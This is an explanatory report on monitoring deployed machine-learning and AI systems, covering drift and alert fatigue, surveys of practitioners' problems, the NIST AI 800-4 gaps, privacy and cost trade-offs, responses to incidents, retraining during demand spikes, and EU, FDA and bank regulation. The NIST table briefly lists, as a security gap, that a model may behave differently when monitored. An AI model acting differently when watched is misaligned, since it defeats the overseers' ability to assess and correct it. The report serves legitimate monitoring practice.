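An event calendar makes alerts too easy to dismiss unless it includes specific predictions. If the calendar lists an event on one day in three, and pipeline faults are unrelated to these events, about a third of the faults will start on an event day. A team that closes an alert whenever the dates match will miss those faults.

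According to Leest and colleagues, organisations widely use information from outside the model, but unsystematically. An engineer might decide to raise an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and record the reason only in a Slack conversation or personal notes. The next team with a similar model has to start again. In the 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues list eleven kinds of data that monitoring tools use. The list includes user activity and business transactions, but not news or suppliers' notices. Systematic scanning of outside events therefore seems to be less common than advice to do it, although companies may do it without publishing anything.

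### What engineers report

The review by Naveed and colleagues includes eight interview studies with 126 participants in total, seven surveys with 720, two focus-group studies with 67 and one workshop with 30. The table combines the problems these studies report with those in papers and websites about monitoring tools.

| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that offer some remedy |
|---|---|---|
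| Finding the cause across connected components | 31 | A few |
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between coverage, cost and false alarms | 19 | 9 |
| Poor alerts and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Missing or late labels | 15 | 8 |
| Privacy and control of data | 10 | 6 |
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |

There are twice as many remedies for drift detection problems as complaints about them, but far fewer remedies for the two most common complaints. In their earlier review of 136 studies, Naveed and colleagues also concluded that researchers often overlook practitioners' difficulties.

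The counts are a rough guide to what people write about and don't measure how many companies have each problem. Of the 94 sources, 39 are websites for monitoring tools, whose owners have a reason to mention problems they sell solutions for. A source counts as offering a remedy even if it deals with only part of the problem.

Causes are hard to find because monitoring covers only part of the system. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application with its business results. None of the 94 sources monitors all five, and only eight monitor four. An engineer may therefore see that predictions have changed but not which table or server changed them. Only two of the sources monitor concept drift itself.

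Evidence is thinnest for chatbots and other generative systems. Of the 50 sources that cover them, 33 are tool websites. One vendor, Sentry, reports that its product speeds up incident resolution by 20–30%, but the review classes such figures as claims that have not been formally evaluated.

In documented practice, software detects a change and sends an alert, and people then investigate largely by hand. Automatic responses mostly consist of blocking unacceptable output or retraining. Naveed and colleagues go much further, recommending that organisations name an owner for each monitor, decide who may approve a response, and keep a catalogue that links each diagnosed cause to an action. Software would at first only suggest actions, then carry them out with a person's approval, and act without approval only once its choices had proved correct. The catalogue and the automated responses are proposals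 for future work, so they don't show that many companies already work this way.

### The problems listed in NIST AI 800-4

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, collects similar complaints from a different group. The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from US federal agencies, 26 outside specialists and 157 participants in a larger meeting. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted everything into six categories.

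| Category | Question | An example of a gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Tracking results over long periods takes extra work |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Operators know little about who their users are and what they intend |
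| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Many organisations don't check for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | Measures of benefit are undeveloped |

Participants talked about human factors more than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security.

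Participants asked who should monitor a system, how often, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" One said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. These comments support the review's finding that responsibilities are unclear, but the organisers invited many of the participants, so the comments can't show how common each problem is. NIST AI 800-4 lists what is missing, but it is not a standard and doesn't tell organisations how to monitor.

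### Too many alerts

Engineers who receive too many false alarms start to ignore alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. A more sensitive monitor can therefore lead them to find fewer real problems. Suppose a monitor raises 60 alerts a week, three of them about real problems, and the team has time to investigate ten. If it picks ten at random, it finds an average of 0.5 real problems a week. With a stricter monitor that raises 12 alerts, two of them real, the team would find about 1.7 a week, even though the monitor misses one of the three real problems.

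One fault can also produce many alerts. A table that arrives late may set off a freshness check, a volume check and dozens of drift tests on the columns calculated from it. Records of how data flow through the pipeline would let software combine these into one alert about the table, but Naveed and colleagues list merging related alerts as an unsolved problem.

Teams can also rank alerts by estimated harm and use past alerts to adjust thresholds. Adjusting thresholds this way requires a record of both dismissed and confirmed alerts. Teams should also check some cases that raised no alert, because reviewing alerts alone reveals false alarms but not misses. Naveed and colleagues advise testing any new threshold on data from a later period, since a threshold that fits last month's data may not suit next month's.

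### Private logs, costs and divided information

The logs most useful for explaining a bad answer may contain medical questions, names or business secrets. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs without invading users' privacy. Removing names isn't always enough, since the time and details of a session may identify someone. An operator can store only categories, as Microsoft does for its office software, or keep full text briefly and restrict who may read it. Either way, engineers have less detail to work with, which is how privacy rules slowed Anthropic's search for its 2025 faults.

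Cost limits how much traffic an operator can check. Suppose a second model can judge an answer for $0.002. Judging all of a million answers a day costs $2,000, while judging a random 1% costs $20. If the error rate is 8%, the sample of 10,000 gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, ignoring the judge's own mistakes. The margin for a single hour is wider, at 2.6 points, because the sample contains only about 417 answers per hour. An operator can keep the sample small on ordinary days and enlarge it when volume or outside news suggests a spike.

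Information about a failure is often split between the provider that hosts a model and the deployer that builds a product on it. Suppose a travel company's chatbot starts giving wrong ferry times. The provider knows whether it changed the model or its servers that day. The travel company knows that a new timetable came out and which customers missed a boat. Sharing this information may be difficult. Rao and colleagues cite papers warning that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

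Deployers can reduce their dependence on the provider by staying on a fixed model version where the provider allows it, running their own test questions daily, and asking for a contract clause that requires advance notice of changes. But workshop participants pointed out that employees may also use AI services through personal accounts or devices, which their employer's logs don't cover.

### Matching the response to the cause

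| Cause | At once | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pipeline | Return to the last working version or pause decisions that depend on the data | Repair the fault, reprocess the damaged records and review past decisions |
| Lasting change in the mix of inputs | Send the cases the model handles badly to people | Reweight the old labelled data or collect new labels, then retrain |
| Lasting change in the correct answers | Have people check the affected cases | Correct or remove outdated examples, then retrain |
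| Recency spike | Force a web search and state what remains unconfirmed | Test whether the system can answer without special treatment |
| Heavy load | Queue or limit requests | Add servers |
| Change by the model's provider | Return to the earlier version if it is still available | Send the provider examples and test its fix |

Rolling back a model doesn't help if the pipeline is at fault, because the older model receives the same damaged data. Repairing the pipeline doesn't undo decisions the company has already made. The music service, for example, can't take back discounts it sent to active subscribers scored as inactive. A team that retrained on the damaged data has to retrain again after the repair.

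Reweighting works only if the correct answer to each input has not changed. The operator can test this before paying for retraining by having people check a small random sample of recent cases.

During a recency spike, an operator can keep a list of names and phrases that always trigger a web search, whatever the router predicts. On January 3, 2026, adding "Maduro" and "Venezuela" would have covered most questions about Maduro's capture. The list needs a review date, and before removing it, the operator should test the same questions with the list turned off.

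Under heavy load, rejecting some requests early can give more people good service than accepting them all. If the servers can finish 100 requests a minute and 130 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes it holds 600 requests, and a new user waits six minutes. Turning away 23% of requests from the start keeps the wait short for everyone else. Adding servers stops the queue from growing only once they are running, and clearing the backlog takes more capacity than keeping up with new requests.

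Naveed and colleagues also recommend evaluating the response by checking whether the original problem has gone, how long recovery took, whether the problem returns, and whether the fix damaged something else. These findings complete the record for the next investigation.

### Whether to retrain on a spike

Retraining on a short spike can make a model worse once the spike ends. Suppose an airline uses a small model to send customers' messages to the right help desk. Some messages, such as "problem with my flight", are ambiguous. On ordinary days, 80% of these concern bookings and 20% concern cancellations, so the model sends them all to the bookings desk and gets 80% of them right. Then volcanic ash closes an airport for three days, and 90% of the ambiguous messages concern cancellations, so the model gets only 10% of them right.

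Engineers retrain the model on the first day's messages and release the new version a day after the closure begins. The new model sends ambiguous messages to the cancellations desk and is right 90% of the time for the remaining two days. When flights resume, it is right only 20% of the time, and it stays in use until the next retraining a week later.

Let D be the length of the spike in days, L the delay before release, R the number of days the new model stays in use afterwards, and v the traffic during the spike as a multiple of normal traffic. Retraining gains 80 percentage points during the spike and loses 60 afterwards. The net number of extra messages that reach the right desk, as a multiple of an ordinary day's ambiguous messages, is

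0.8 × v × (D − L) − 0.6 × R.

With normal traffic, this is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 7 = −2.6, so retraining does more harm than good. If traffic triples during the closure, the result is 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6, so retraining is slightly better than doing nothing. The decision depends as much on how long the model stays in use after the spike as on how well it performs during the spike.

A temporary rule would do better in both cases. If the airline sends ambiguous messages to the cancellations desk from the second day until the airport reopens, it gets the gain during the spike without the later loss. A rule is also usually quicker to introduce than a retrained model, and easier to remove.

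Training on a longer period also protects against spikes. Suppose the airline trains on 12 weeks of messages that include the three-day closure at triple traffic. The closure counts as nine days alongside the 81 ordinary ones, so the cancellation share is (81 × 20% + 9 × 90%)/90 = 27%. The model still sends ambiguous messages to the bookings desk, which is right once flights resume. But a longer period also slows the response to a lasting change. If the cancellation share rose to 90% for good and traffic stayed normal, the 12-week average would take 36 days to reach 50%, and the model would be wrong about most ambiguous messages until then.

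One reason to update quickly is that fraudsters who find a method that works may go on using it until somebody stops them, so waiting to see whether the change lasts gives them more time. At the start of a surge, organisations may not be able to tell from the data whether it will last, but they often can from outside information. For example, a closed airport will reopen, while a new law will probably stay in force.

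A news event can cause both a temporary change and a lasting one. After Maduro's capture, the surge of questions about Venezuela was temporary, but the old answer about its president stayed wrong. A chatbot's operator should therefore update the facts quickly, usually through retrieval, without training the model to treat a tenth of all future questions as being about Venezuela. Retrieval also makes it much easier to fix any errors in early reports, which a model trained on those reports would keep even after news organisations corrected them.

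An operator that retrains quickly should test the new model on data from before the event as well as on recent data. In the airline's case, testing on the older data would have revealed the fall from 80% to 20% before release. Such a fall is acceptable only if the old conditions are unlikely to return.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act places the main monitoring duty on the provider of a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as judging creditworthiness, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The current text of *Article 72*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from deployers. The monitoring must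 be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan, but the article prescribes no drift test, error threshold or checking interval.

Most of the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them after technical standards and national oversight arrangements fell behind schedule. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists a delay of 16 months for sensitive uses, to December 2, 2027, and 12 months for products, to August 2, 2028. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan, so some providers may have only three months to use it before the requirements apply.

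Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists the monitoring duty as applying to some products since August 2, 2026. Even if that is right, a provider could not yet do everything the article describes, because the requirements it must check the system against have been delayed.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer may need the agency's approval to retrain a device's model. It can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved device that follows such a plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission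 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is nonbinding.

US guidance on monitoring such devices in use is less settled. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* describes a draft that covers a device's whole life, including its management after release. In early 2026, the FDA still listed that guidance among the documents it planned to finalise. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the agency has also asked the public how to measure performance in clinical use and which data to rely on.

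On April 17, 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change, and adjusting or rebuilding it if it doesn't. The same principles apply to models banks buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

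The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot built on a large language model. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems themselves. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.
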